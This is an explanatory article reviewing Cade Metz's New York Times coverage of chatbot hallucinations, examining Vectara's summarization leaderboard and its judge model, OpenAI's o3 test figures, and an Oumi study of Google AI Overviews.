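# Cade Metz's reporting on chatbot hallucination rates and reliability

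## What has Cade Metz reported about chatbots making things up?

Cade Metz covers artificial intelligence as a technology correspondent for The New York Times. According to his Penguin Random House profile, he was previously a senior staff writer at Wired, and his first book was *Genius Makers*, about the people who brought AI to Google and Facebook. Since December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he has reported, alone and with colleagues, that chatbots state falsehoods as fact, and he has tried to establish how often they do it and why.

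A chatbot runs on a large language model, which engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false, or that has no support in the text the model is working from. An answer is factually accurate if it is true of the world, and faithful if it says only what its source text supports, whether or not the source is true. Suppose a magazine article wrongly reports that Mark Twain once worked for Levi Strauss, the San Francisco jeans maker. A summary that repeats the claim is faithful to the article but factually wrong. If a summary adds that Twain's real name was Samuel Clemens, which the article never mentions, the addition is true but unfaithful. Metz's early articles are about factual accuracy, while his best-known figures, from November 2023, measure faithfulness.

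### The first articles

The Twain story comes from *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?* (Metz, 2022), published on December 10. Metz drew on months of conversations with people who build and use chatbots. One of the users was Aaron Margolis, a data scientist in Virginia and one of the few outsiders with access to LaMDA, Google's conversational system. Margolis asked LaMDA to chat as if it were Mark Twain. It soon described Twain meeting Strauss and working for him in San Francisco in the mid-1800s. Metz wrote that the two men did live in the city at the same time but never worked together. When Margolis gave ChatGPT the same request, it wrongly stated that the title frog of a short story could talk.

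This is weak evidence because it is one man's experience with two systems, and Margolis had asked for an impersonation, which can encourage invention. But it is a good example of the form these errors take, since the output placed a job that never existed in the right city and decades. Margolis compared the output to a film by Aaron Sorkin, the screenwriter of *The Social Network*, in which some parts are true and others are not.

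Metz introduced the term here ("Scientists call that problem 'hallucination'") and explained that chatbots reshape what they have learned into something new with no regard for whether it is true. OpenAI warned its users that ChatGPT "may occasionally generate incorrect information", and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said that training on users' ratings had enabled the model to admit mistakes. Meta had just taken down the online preview of its own chatbot, Galactica, after it repeatedly produced incorrect and biased output. The article also covered deliberate propaganda. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, told Metz he feared that people would program millions of bots to argue for a point of view.

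Metz then wrote two explanatory pieces. *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Tell Lies and Act Weird?* (Metz, 2023), published on February 26, covered the false and hostile replies that users were getting from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. *What Makes A.I. Chatbots Go Wrong?* (The New York Times, 2023), published on March 29 as Metz's installment in a five-part newsletter series, covered how chatbot mishaps happen.

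### The test of May 2023

Until then, Metz had mostly relied on errors that other people had run into. In *When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate* (2023), published in The New York Times on May 1, he and his colleague Karen Weise reported the paper's own test, which asked chatbots when the Times had first reported on "artificial intelligence". ChatGPT answered July 10, 1956, and cited an article headlined "Machines Will Be Capable of Learning, Solving Problems, Scientists Predict", about a conference at Dartmouth College. The conference took place, but the article does not exist. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly gave wrong answers and also cited nonexistent articles, and Bing supplied a realistic-looking web address on the Times's site. According to the paper's archives, its coverage of early research on thinking machines went back to the 1930s, but the phrase "artificial intelligence"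 first appeared in 1963.

The question was a good choice because the Times could check the answers against its own archive. Citing an article that never existed is wrong on any reading of the question, though the wording is slightly ambiguous, since someone might count the 1930s articles as reports on artificial intelligence.

One question is enough to show that chatbots fabricate answers and that the problem was not confined to one company's product. The three chatbots were not independent cases, though, because Microsoft had built Bing's on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The test cannot show how often fabrication happens. A hallucination rate is a share of some total, and Weise and Metz gave no total. The closest they came to a count was the word "repeatedly". They also did not report whether they had tried other questions, including any that the chatbots got right. A question about the history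 of a newspaper's vocabulary is probably harder than most of what people ask, so even a thousand repetitions of it would reveal little about ordinary use.

A fourth result was that ChatGPT Plus, the version OpenAI sold for $20 a month, consistently avoided answering the question. Researchers call this abstention. It is not a hallucination, but it doesn't help a person who wants the date. Weise and Metz suggested that the cause might be reinforcement learning (here, training the model on people's ratings of its answers) or some other change at OpenAI.

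The companies were better placed to count their chatbots' errors. Sarah Bird, a leader of Microsoft's work on responsible AI, told the reporters that Microsoft did not check the Bing chatbot's answers in real time but checked a small portion of them afterwards. Microsoft also used GPT-4 to compare the chatbot's responses with the underlying data and rate its performance. The article, published in the spring of 2023, gives examples of errors but no error rate, and it includes no figures from either of Microsoft's checks.

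The Times later reworded a second example in the same article, in which ChatGPT was asked how James Joyce and Vladimir Lenin first met. ChatGPT replied that they met at the Cafe Odéon in Zurich in 1916. *On Chatbots and Other Hallucinators* (Simanaitis, 2023) quotes the reply in full. The Times first wrote that "there is no evidence they ever did" meet. Within 29 days, it had changed this to "an encounter that has never been confirmed", according to News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles. It also changed the next sentence, which had described "fabrications like these" as common, to cover "fabrications and definitive statements on uncertain history". The tracked text carries no correction notice, but News Sniffer may not capture such notices, so whether the Times published one is unconfirmed.

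The revision, though short, changes the error attributed to ChatGPT. Under the original wording, it had invented a meeting between Joyce and Lenin, but under the revised wording it had stated as settled something that the historical record leaves open. Both men lived in Zurich during the First World War, and the blogger Althouse (2023) reproduced a reader's comment pointing out that Tom Stoppard's play *Travesties* puts them in the Zurich library. The reader guessed that chatbots learn from fiction as well as fact, which is plausible, though nobody has traced this answer to the play. A person checking the answer could not simply mark it false, so anyone counting hallucinations has to decide whether to include overconfident answers like this one.

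### The objection to the word

The tech industry calls such errors hallucinations, but Weise and Metz reported that some researchers consider the word "too much of a euphemism". They did not name the researchers or explain the objection. The researchers presumably object that the word makes a serious defect sound like a passing oddity, since the article's next sentence is about people inside tech companies who worry that users will rely too heavily on chatbots for medical and legal advice. Weise and Metz also quoted an internal Microsoft document that described the new systems as "built to be persuasive, not truthful".

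Another objection to the word "hallucination" is that it misdescribes the mechanism. A person hallucinates when normally working senses temporarily fail, but a language model has no such senses. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, described it in Fortune (2023) as a system for "modeling the likelihood of different strings of word forms", so by her description it produces true and false sentences in the same way. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who also co-founded an AI company, made a similar point in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), saying, "They're plausibility engines." Metz's March newsletter warned readers against anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into machines, and its glossary defined both that term and "hallucination", a word for something that happens to people.

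Metz kept the word "hallucination" but usually attributed it to others, to "scientists" in 2022 and to "some A.I. researchers" in May 2025. The headlines of May 2023 and May 2025 use it without attribution. The better argument for keeping the word is that researchers already publish their error rates under that name. But it needs a tighter definition than the one in the newsletter's glossary, which covered answers that are "factually incorrect, irrelevant or nonsensical". A test that counted irrelevant answers would produce a different rate from one that counted only false ones.

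### Harms in 2023

Some of the early errors embarrassed the companies but did little other damage. When Google unveiled Bard in February 2023, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Metz recalled in a November 2023 article that Bing's chatbot had given false information about the clothing chain Gap, Mexican nightlife and the singer Billie Eilish. The Indian newspaper DT Next republished the article without his byline as *Beware*.

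Other cases caused practical problems. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily barred answers written with ChatGPT because, as The New York Times newsletter explained, the chatbot had made it far too easy to submit plausible but incorrect ones. Part of the difficulty was volume, since a wrong answer now took seconds to produce but a knowledgeable person still needed time to refute it. In March 2023, a lawyer submitted a 10-page brief to a federal judge in Manhattan that cited half a dozen court cases ChatGPT had made up. An invented case has a name and a citation like a real one, so a reader has to look it up to discover that it doesn't exist.

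Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, told Weise and Metz that he would not ask a chatbot a question unless he already knew the answer. Followed strictly, this advice would rule out using chatbots for reference. Weise and Metz also cited an OpenAI paper's warning that hallucinations may become more dangerous as models become more truthful. People who find a chatbot reliable on subjects they know will tend to trust it on subjects they don't, so a lower error rate may not by itself mean less harm.

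The same November article went beyond individual cases and reported an estimate by Vectara, a start-up in Palo Alto, that chatbots invent information in 3 to 27 percent of their summaries of news articles. In May 2025, Metz and Weise reported that newer systems were making more errors, and Metz returned to the subject in April 2026.

### The Times's lawsuit

The New York Times article *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (2025) discloses that the paper, Metz's employer, has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the companies he writes about, for copyright infringement over news content related to AI systems, and that both companies deny the claims. The Times filed the suit in December 2023, so the articles from December 2022 to November 2023 predate it.

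The central dispute is over copying, and how often ChatGPT makes mistakes would not decide it. Still, the Times has an interest in how the public sees these products, so readers have reason to ask where its numbers come from. In the 2025 article, most of the figures for OpenAI's models came from OpenAI's own tests, so they are hard to attribute to the paper's bias, though the reporters chose and framed them.

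The suit has no final ruling. Allyn (2025) reported in *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* that Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, narrowed the suit in March 2025 but refused OpenAI's request to throw it out. It is now one of about a dozen similar cases combined before Stein. In September 2026 the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked him for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The main issue is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times argues that the companies copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes for it. OpenAI replies that the law lets it train models on publicly available works and that copyright does not protect reported facts. The Justice Department filed a brief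 supporting OpenAI.

The tone has been sharper outside the courtroom. On October 30, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, rightly treats that phrase as one litigant's position. A week later, Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs from outside parties, some for each side and some for neither, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. As of mid-November 2026, he had not ruled on fair use, and any trial would come in 2027.

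## What did the Vectara study measure, and how far can its rates be trusted?

*Chatbots May 'Hallucinate' More Often Than Many Realize*, Metz's article of November 6, 2023, broke Vectara's range of 3 to 27 percent down by company. OpenAI's systems had the lowest rate, around 3 percent. Meta's were around 5 percent, Anthropic's Claude 2 was above 8, and a Google system called Palm chat had the highest, 27. A rate of 3 percent means that Vectara's software found something unsupported in 3 of every 100 summaries that a model wrote of short articles, most of them news.

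Vectara measured how often chatbots hallucinate when summarizing articles, not how often they hallucinate in general. "You would have to look at all of the world's information" to measure the general rate, Simon Hughes, the researcher who led the project, told Metz, because people can ask a chatbot almost anything. That is a little too strong, since a company could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of real conversations. But only the companies hold those conversations, checking them takes skilled people a lot of time, and the rate would change whenever people's questions did. Summaries are much easier to check because everything the model needs is in the article. According to the text that DT Next republished, Amr Awadallah, Vectara's chief executive, said the team had supplied 10 to 20 facts at a time and called it "a fundamental problem" that errors still appeared.

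The researchers also argued that rates may be higher on other tasks, though they had not tested any. That expectation is reasonable for obscure questions that a chatbot has to answer without being given a text, but much less so for well-known facts such as the capital of France.

### How Vectara produced the rates

Vectara described its method in *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* and in the notes to its public ranking, the *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023). It sent 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from the CNN / Daily Mail corpus, one at a time to each of 11 models. The instruction was always the same: summarize the core information concisely and stick to the passage.

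Vectara then ran each summary through the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a small language model it had trained to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. HHEM takes an article and a summary and returns a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully faithful. Vectara says that in its current test, any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. One invented detail can be enough to fail a summary, and each failed summary counts once, however many details it invents.

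Finally, Vectara divided each model's failures by the number of documents. Some models had refused some of the articles, apparently because mentions of violence or pornography in ordinary news stories set off their content filters. Vectara therefore counted only the 831 documents that every model had summarized, so that it compared the models on the same articles. The current test instead divides by the number of summaries each model produced. The choice can make a small difference even between similar models. GPT-4 Turbo, which Vectara added days later, tied with GPT-4 on the shared documents but was about 0.3 points worse on the full set.

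With 831 documents, GPT-4's 3.0 percent is about 25 summaries and GPT-3.5's 3.5 percent is about 29, a difference too small to rank the two models. Choosing different articles for the test could by itself have put GPT-4's rate anywhere between roughly 2 and 4 percent.

The table shows the main results from November 2023. The last column gives the rates for the same models in April 2025, after Vectara replaced its judge.

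| Model | Rate, Nov. 2023 | Articles summarized | Average words | Rate, Apr. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 3.0% | 100% | 81 | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 3.5% | 99.6% | 84 | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 5.1% | 99.9% | 85 | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 5.6% | 99.6% | 120 | 11.3% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 8.5% | 99.3% | 88 | 17.4% |
| Palm (Google) | 12.1% | 92.4% | 36 | new summaries |
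| Palm chat (Google) | 27.2% | 88.8% | 221 | not listed |

The 27 percent figure comes from a single model, Google's Palm chat. The other ten scored between 3.0 and 12.1 percent, so "3 to 12 percent, with one exception" would have described the results better than "3 to 27". Palm chat also wrote by far the longest summaries, averaging 221 words although the instruction asked for a concise one, and longer summaries have more room for invented details. But length can't fully explain the high rate, since Google's other model, Palm, averaged only 36 words and still had the second-highest rate.

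Vectara published some of the errors, which vary a good deal in seriousness. One article described a police search of a warehouse near Ashbourne, where officers found plants in "an elaborate grow house". Palm's summary called them cannabis plants, which is a fair guess, and valued them at £100,000, which has no basis in the article. Given one sentence about Veeru Devgan, a Bollywood stunt choreographer, Palm chat added a paragraph of biography that credited him with a film someone else directed and called his brother his son. Another article said that the actor Mark Wahlberg was a fan of the boxer Manny Pacquiao, but a different model's summary said that Pacquiao was a fan of Wahlberg. Anyone can confirm these errors by comparing the summaries with the articles, so the finding that models add to a text they have been told to stick to does not depend on HHEM.

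### Faithful is not the same as true

The test measures only whether a summary is faithful to its source article, so the 3 percent is not the chance that a given answer from ChatGPT is false. The Prompt's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, an issue of an AI newsletter, questioned whether "Madrid, capital of Spain" would count as a hallucination if the article mentioned only Madrid. By Vectara's definition it would, because a correct summary contains no additions, but HHEM may not flag such harmless ones.

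Metz's article partly blurs the distinction between factual accuracy and accurate summarization. It opens with fake court cases and nonsense about the James Webb telescope, which are factual errors, and then says Vectara was trying to find out "how often chatbots veer from the truth". Metz later explains that the chatbots in the study were not repeating untruths from the internet and "just get the summarization wrong". A reader who stopped after the opening paragraphs could easily have taken 3 percent as ChatGPT's overall error rate.

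In its notes, Vectara called summarization "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". But the April 2025 version of those notes gives a reason to doubt this. Explaining why it did not simply quiz models on well-known facts, Vectara wrote that most hallucinations, in its author's "admittedly subjective experience", involve facts that are rarely discussed or on which a model has seen conflicting information. Summarizing an article does not require recalling such facts, so a model could do it very faithfully and still be unreliable about an obscure date.

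The analogy works better for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Bing's chatbot worked this way, and so does the service Vectara sells. The model's job is close to summarizing, so its rate on Vectara's test is useful information. But the test doesn't measure how well the system searches. As Vectara put it, the test estimates how accurate such systems are when they receive accurate search results.

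### The copying objection

A model that copied a few sentences from the article word for word would have a hallucination rate of zero. The Prompt also made this point, and added that models that paraphrase may write better summaries as a result but could look worse than models that copy.

Vectara conceded the point in the first version of its notes, answering "Absolutely" and explaining that it was testing consistency with the source and that the quality of a summary is a separate question. It later also agreed with a questioner who called the metric "very hackable", but replied that a model built to copy would do badly at everything else and that none of the models had been trained on HHEM's output. It advised against using the rate as a standalone measure.

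That is a good answer to the worry about cheating, but a weaker one for ordinary models, which copy to different degrees without anyone intending it. Vectara pointed to the average lengths as evidence that models were not scoring well just by giving very short replies, but an 81-word summary can consist of three or four borrowed sentences. Vectara published the summaries, so outsiders could help settle this by counting the phrases each one shares with its article. The possibility of copying is a reason not to treat the leaderboard as a ranking of summarizers, but it does little to weaken the claim that models invent things, since copying can only have pushed the rates down.

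### Errors by the judge

James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave Metz a different caveat. "The hallucination detector could be fooled — or hallucinate itself," he said. HHEM produces only a score, so it can't hallucinate the way a chatbot does, but it can be fooled. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, which announced a later version, gives the example of a summary that named a director and two writers of the film *Boyhood*, though the source text didn't mention who had directed or written it. The open version of the first HHEM gave this summary 0.98, close to a perfect score, while the new version gave it 0.26.

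The first HHEM also had a length limit of 512, presumably counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is somewhat under 400 English words for the article and summary together. If an article ran longer, its end may have been cut off, and HHEM could have marked a faithful summary sentence as unsupported.

Vectara defended using a model as the judge by arguing that people could not recheck thousands of summaries each time a company released a new model, and that detecting a hallucination is much easier than never producing one. Both points are fair, but checking a few hundred of the summaries by hand would have shown how often HHEM was wrong on them. Vectara's post gives only HHEM's results on public benchmarks. On one of them, SummaC, its balanced accuracy was 76.4 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad summaries the judge catches and the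 share of good ones it passes, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

A made-up example shows what errors of this kind do to a hallucination rate. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. If a model's true rate is *p*, the rate that the judge reports is

reported rate = 0.80 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

If a model with a true hallucination rate of 3 percent writes 1,000 summaries, the judge catches 24 of the 30 bad ones and wrongly flags about 49 of the 970 good ones. The reported rate is about 7.3 percent, more than double the true rate, and two-thirds of the flagged summaries are fine. If the true rate is 27 percent, the judge catches 216 of the 270 bad summaries and wrongly flags about 37 of the 730 good ones, so the reported rate is about 25.3 percent, close to the true rate. The reported rate is much less accurate for the model with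 fewer hallucinations because that model produces far more good summaries that the judge can wrongly flag.

HHEM cannot have had exactly these error rates. A judge that wrongly flagged 5 percent of good summaries would report a hallucination rate of about 5 percent even for a flawless model, and HHEM reported 3.0 percent for GPT-4. So it must have wrongly flagged few of GPT-4's good summaries, but this doesn't show how many bad ones it missed. If it caught only half of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the good ones, a reported rate of 3 percent would mean a true rate of about 4 percent. If all its flags were mistakes, the true rate could be close to zero.

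Errors that were the same for every model would shrink the gaps between models but not change their order. The order becomes doubtful when a judge handles one model's style of writing worse than another's, and the last column of the table suggests that this happened. The average lengths and answer rates of the OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic models are identical in 2023 and 2025, so Vectara had almost certainly rescored the old summaries with its new judge, HHEM-2.1. GPT-4's rate fell from 3.0 to 1.8 percent, while Claude 2's rose from 8.5 to 17.4 percent. Claude 2's rate was about three times GPT-4's under the old judge and nearly ten times under the new one. Two of Meta's models that had been half a point apart were now more than five points apart. If HHEM-2.1 had existed in November 2023, Metz would have reported quite different numbers for the same summaries, but he would still have reported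 that OpenAI's models did best. A gap as wide as the one between GPT-4 and Palm chat is also hard to attribute to the judge.

The newer judge did better than the older one in Vectara's own comparisons, but its rates may still be wrong. FaithBench is a collection of deliberately hard cases, made up of summaries by ten language models in which people marked the hallucinations by hand. Even the best detectors had an accuracy near 50 percent on it. Most ordinary summaries are easier to judge, so the detectors are not necessarily wrong half the time on those. But as models improve, blatant inventions become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors is presumably subtle, like those in FaithBench. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), purpose-built detectors like HHEM struggled with such subtle errors.

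*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a 2025 paper about work at Vectara, offers a remedy called FaithJudge. FaithJudge gives a powerful general-purpose language model the source text and several other models' responses to it, in which people have marked the hallucinations. The language model then uses those examples to judge a new response. FaithJudge agreed with human judgments notably more often than existing automated methods did, and it also covers question answering and the conversion of data into text. But it works only for sources whose responses people have annotated, so people must annotate responses to each new article by hand.

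Vectara also partly changed its mind with FaithJudge. When it launched HHEM-2.1, it had argued against using large language models as judges because they are slow and expensive, may share the blind spots of the models they assess, and can give different verdicts after a company updates them. These objections still apply to FaithJudge, though the human examples should make its verdicts steadier.

### Vectara's commercial interest

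Vectara sells a service that answers questions from a company's own documents, so it gains when businesses worry about hallucinations and want tools to limit them. In his article, Metz described this business, mentioned its $28.5 million in seed funding, and reported that Hughes and Awadallah wanted people to be wary even of Vectara's own service. The launch post was more openly promotional, announcing that Vectara would build HHEM's scores into its platform and develop its own summarization models. By April 2025 Vectara was grading one of those models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, against its competitors' models, and it was fourth on the leaderboard with a rate of 0.9 percent.

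The best safeguard in 2023 was that Vectara released the judge, the articles and the summaries, so a skeptic could rerun the scoring or read the flagged summaries. Nothing in the results looks rigged, but the two top-ranked models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were the ones Vectara offered its customers at the time.

Outsiders can check less of the work now. HHEM-2.1 is a commercial product with a separate open variant, and the test articles have been private since late 2025. Vectara has a good reason to keep them private, because developers could otherwise train their models on the test. But readers now have to take more on trust from a company with a commercial interest, and the post introducing the new test ends by recommending two Vectara products.

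### The rebuilt test

By 2025 the original test had become so easy that it could no longer distinguish the best models from one another. In August, more than 20 models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had rates below 2 percent. In that range, a few misjudged summaries can change the ranking. Late in 2025, Vectara replaced the 1,000 short documents with more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and Vectara classes about half as high-complexity text, such as a passage from a reference manual on how a processor starts up.

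Rates rose sharply on the new test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had the lowest rate at 3.3 percent, while Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10 percent. On the old articles in August, GPT-5 at its high setting had scored 1.4 percent and Flash-Lite 2.9 percent, so the new test reversed their order.

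GPT-4's 3 percent from 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6 percent don't show that hallucination quadrupled, because Vectara changed the articles, the judge and the way it chose which documents to count. It also rewrote the instruction, which now forbids inference (the cannabis in the Ashbourne summary would break that rule) and limits a summary to 20 percent of the article's length. Longer and more complex articles produced higher rates, which explains part of the rise, but with so many changes at once nobody can say how much each contributed. Similar rates from the two versions aren't equivalent either. Flash-Lite's 3.3 percent on long technical and legal texts is probably a better performance than GPT-4's 3.0 percent on short news stories.

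Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a comparison on a small website, gives March 2026 rates of 10.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The site calls Gemini the best of the three flagship models it compared, but even with 7,700 articles, chance alone can move a rate of that size by about 0.7 points in either direction. Vectara has also changed the judge again. The software directory DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists HHEM-2.3 as the current version and May 11, 2026, as the leaderboard's last update.

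## Were hallucinations getting worse, as Metz reported in 2025?

In May 2025, Metz and Weise reported that the newest reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, "are generating more errors, not fewer." The Star in Malaysia ran their article as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse*. In OpenAI's own tests, the claim was true of the models the company released that spring. The evidence that reasoning models in general were getting worse was much weaker, and later models did better on factual questions.

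The article opens with a support bot at Cursor, a tool for programmers. In April 2025 the bot told several customers that they could no longer use Cursor on more than one computer. No such policy existed, and some customers canceled their accounts. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, apologized on Reddit for "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". The case shows that one false sentence can cause a lot of trouble, but not that hallucinations were getting worse. The article does not identify the model behind the bot, and a bot could have made the same mistake in 2023.

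### OpenAI's own tests

Most of the evidence came from two tests that OpenAI ran. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 short factual questions, each with one checkable answer, and PersonQA has questions on publicly available facts about people. On PersonQA, o3, then OpenAI's most powerful system, hallucinated 33 percent of the time, more than twice the rate of the older o1. The smaller o4-mini reached 48 percent. On SimpleQA, the rates were 44 percent for o1, 51 percent for o3 and 79 percent for o4-mini.

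These figures appear in the models' system card, a document on safety testing that OpenAI (2025) published at launch. The same table gives each model's accuracy, which Metz and Weise left out.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
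| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

The last column is 100 minus the other two. This assumes that both are percentages of all questions, which OpenAI doesn't state in the card but which fits the numbers.

Out of 100 PersonQA questions, o1 answered 63 and got 47 right, while o3 answered 92 and got 59 right. So o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. o1 could have produced the same result by guessing at most of the questions it declined. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in the card, writing that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. It added that the effect was minor on SimpleQA and that it needed more research to understand the cause. Metz and Weise reported the need for more research but not the explanation.

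They also wrote that as the models' math had improved, "their handle on facts has gotten shakier". But o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 on both tests.

o3's higher rate of false answers is still a problem, even though it abstained less often than o1. Someone asking about a public figure was twice as likely to get a false answer from o3 as from o1, and a false answer usually does more harm than "I don't know". Even on the PersonQA questions it answered, o3 was right only 64 percent of the time, against 75 percent for o1. If a wrong answer counts against a model as much as a right one counts for it, o1 scores higher on both tests, by 31 points to 26 on PersonQA and by 3 to −2 on SimpleQA. Metz and Weise were right that the newer model was less trustworthy, but wrong to describe this as a loss of knowledge.

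The 79 percent figure deserves less weight than the article gave it. It is the rate for o4-mini, but it appears near the top of the article, before any mention of the model or the test. OpenAI expected a small model to know less and hallucinate more, so comparing o4-mini with o1 mixes up the effect of size with the effect of being newer. OpenAI also chose both tests to draw out hallucinations, so 79 percent is a poor guide to how often the model hallucinates in everyday answers. Outsiders also could not repeat the PersonQA test. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not shared any further details of it.

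### Are reasoning models worse?

Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that "hallucinations are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", though the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's figures can't settle whether this is true because o1, the model used for comparison, is also a reasoning model. A better test is to compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same developer.

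Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* makes four such comparisons using its summarization test, and the reasoning model has the higher rate in each. The gap is large for two Chinese developers. DeepSeek's R1 hallucinated in 14.3 percent of its summaries, against 3.9 percent for its ordinary V3, and Qwen's reasoning model did so in 16.1 percent, against 3.0 percent for its ordinary model. But OpenAI's o1 was at 2.4 percent, against 1.5 for GPT-4o, and Google's reasoning model was at 1.8, against 1.3. The test used about 1,000 articles, so those last two gaps amount to about nine and five summaries, which could easily be chance. Metz and Weise wrote that independent tests indicated rising rates for Google's reasoning models as well, but they gave no figure for those models.

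Vectara also asked V3 to think step by step, and its hallucination rate fell to 1.5 percent. When Vectara gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written for each article, the rate was 3.3 percent, slightly below V3's usual rate. Both results support Raila's reply, since working through steps did not by itself produce more hallucinations.

Most of R1's extra hallucinations were also what Vectara calls "benign", meaning that the source text doesn't contain them but common knowledge supports them. One source text said only that a comedian and a rapper host a show called *Weekly Idol*, and R1's summary called it a South Korean television show. Another gave case counts for a disease as of March 14, and R1 identified the disease as COVID-19.

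Five people reviewed R1's and V3's summaries of 50 articles. Vectara had picked the articles at random from those where HHEM, its judge model, flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. The reviewers found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. The hallucinations were benign in 33 of those R1 summaries and 7 of those V3 summaries.

Vectara warned that this way of choosing articles may have inflated the benign share. The warning is fair for R1's hallucinations as a whole, but the sample is still good for explaining the gap between the two models, because articles on which HHEM gave both the same verdict add nothing to the gap. In the sample, 13 of R1's summaries and 12 of V3's had more serious hallucinations, so nearly all of R1's excess consisted of extra detail that a reader would probably accept. The 14.3 percent is therefore weak evidence that R1 had a poorer grasp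 of facts, though extra detail still matters for some uses (a summary of a medical record shouldn't add a likely diagnosis, even a correct one).

The article's figure of 6.8 percent for o3 on Vectara's test is better evidence that hallucinations were getting worse. It was well above o1's rate, and abstention can't explain the difference because models rarely refuse to summarize an article. But the increase was short-lived. By August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, set to reason at length, had a rate of 1.4 percent on Vectara's short articles.

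### The test of Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026 Tripp Mickle, Metz and other Times reporters examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini models write at the top of its search results. The article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, begins with Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The Overview's answer was that there were no credible reports of his death, but directly below it was a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding his death.

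This article drew on a much larger sample than the newspaper's one-question test of 2023. At the Times's request, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA questions, once in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent, so the share of wrong answers fell by about two-fifths. In Google's own analysis, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time without the search engine. Reading search results first seems to prevent many errors, although Oumi's and Google's tests were not identical.

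The Times also reported that the share of correct answers that were ungrounded, meaning the sources they linked to did not fully support them, rose from 37 percent in October to 56 percent in February. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" asked Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive.

The examples show that the two problems are separate. Google's Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened on May 11, 1986. One of the Overview's links was to a Facebook page with no opening date, and another was to a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Another Overview linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma among its members, but said there was no record of his induction. An answer can also match its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about winning a fictitious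 hot-dog-eating championship, and a day later Google ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs.

The Times slightly misdescribed the 37 and 56 percent figures. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that they are shares of all the Overviews, not just the correct ones, and cover only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable results from both versions. With Gemini 2, 89 percent of the answers were correct and 37 percent were correct but ungrounded, so 42 percent of the correct answers were ungrounded. With Gemini 3, 94 percent were correct and 56 percent were correct but ungrounded, which raises the share to 60 percent. The rise is about as large as the Times reported and too large to attribute to chance. In Oumi's larger set of 1,609 Gemini 3 Overviews, 57 percent of the correct answers were ungrounded, so the Times was right that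 more than half lacked full support.

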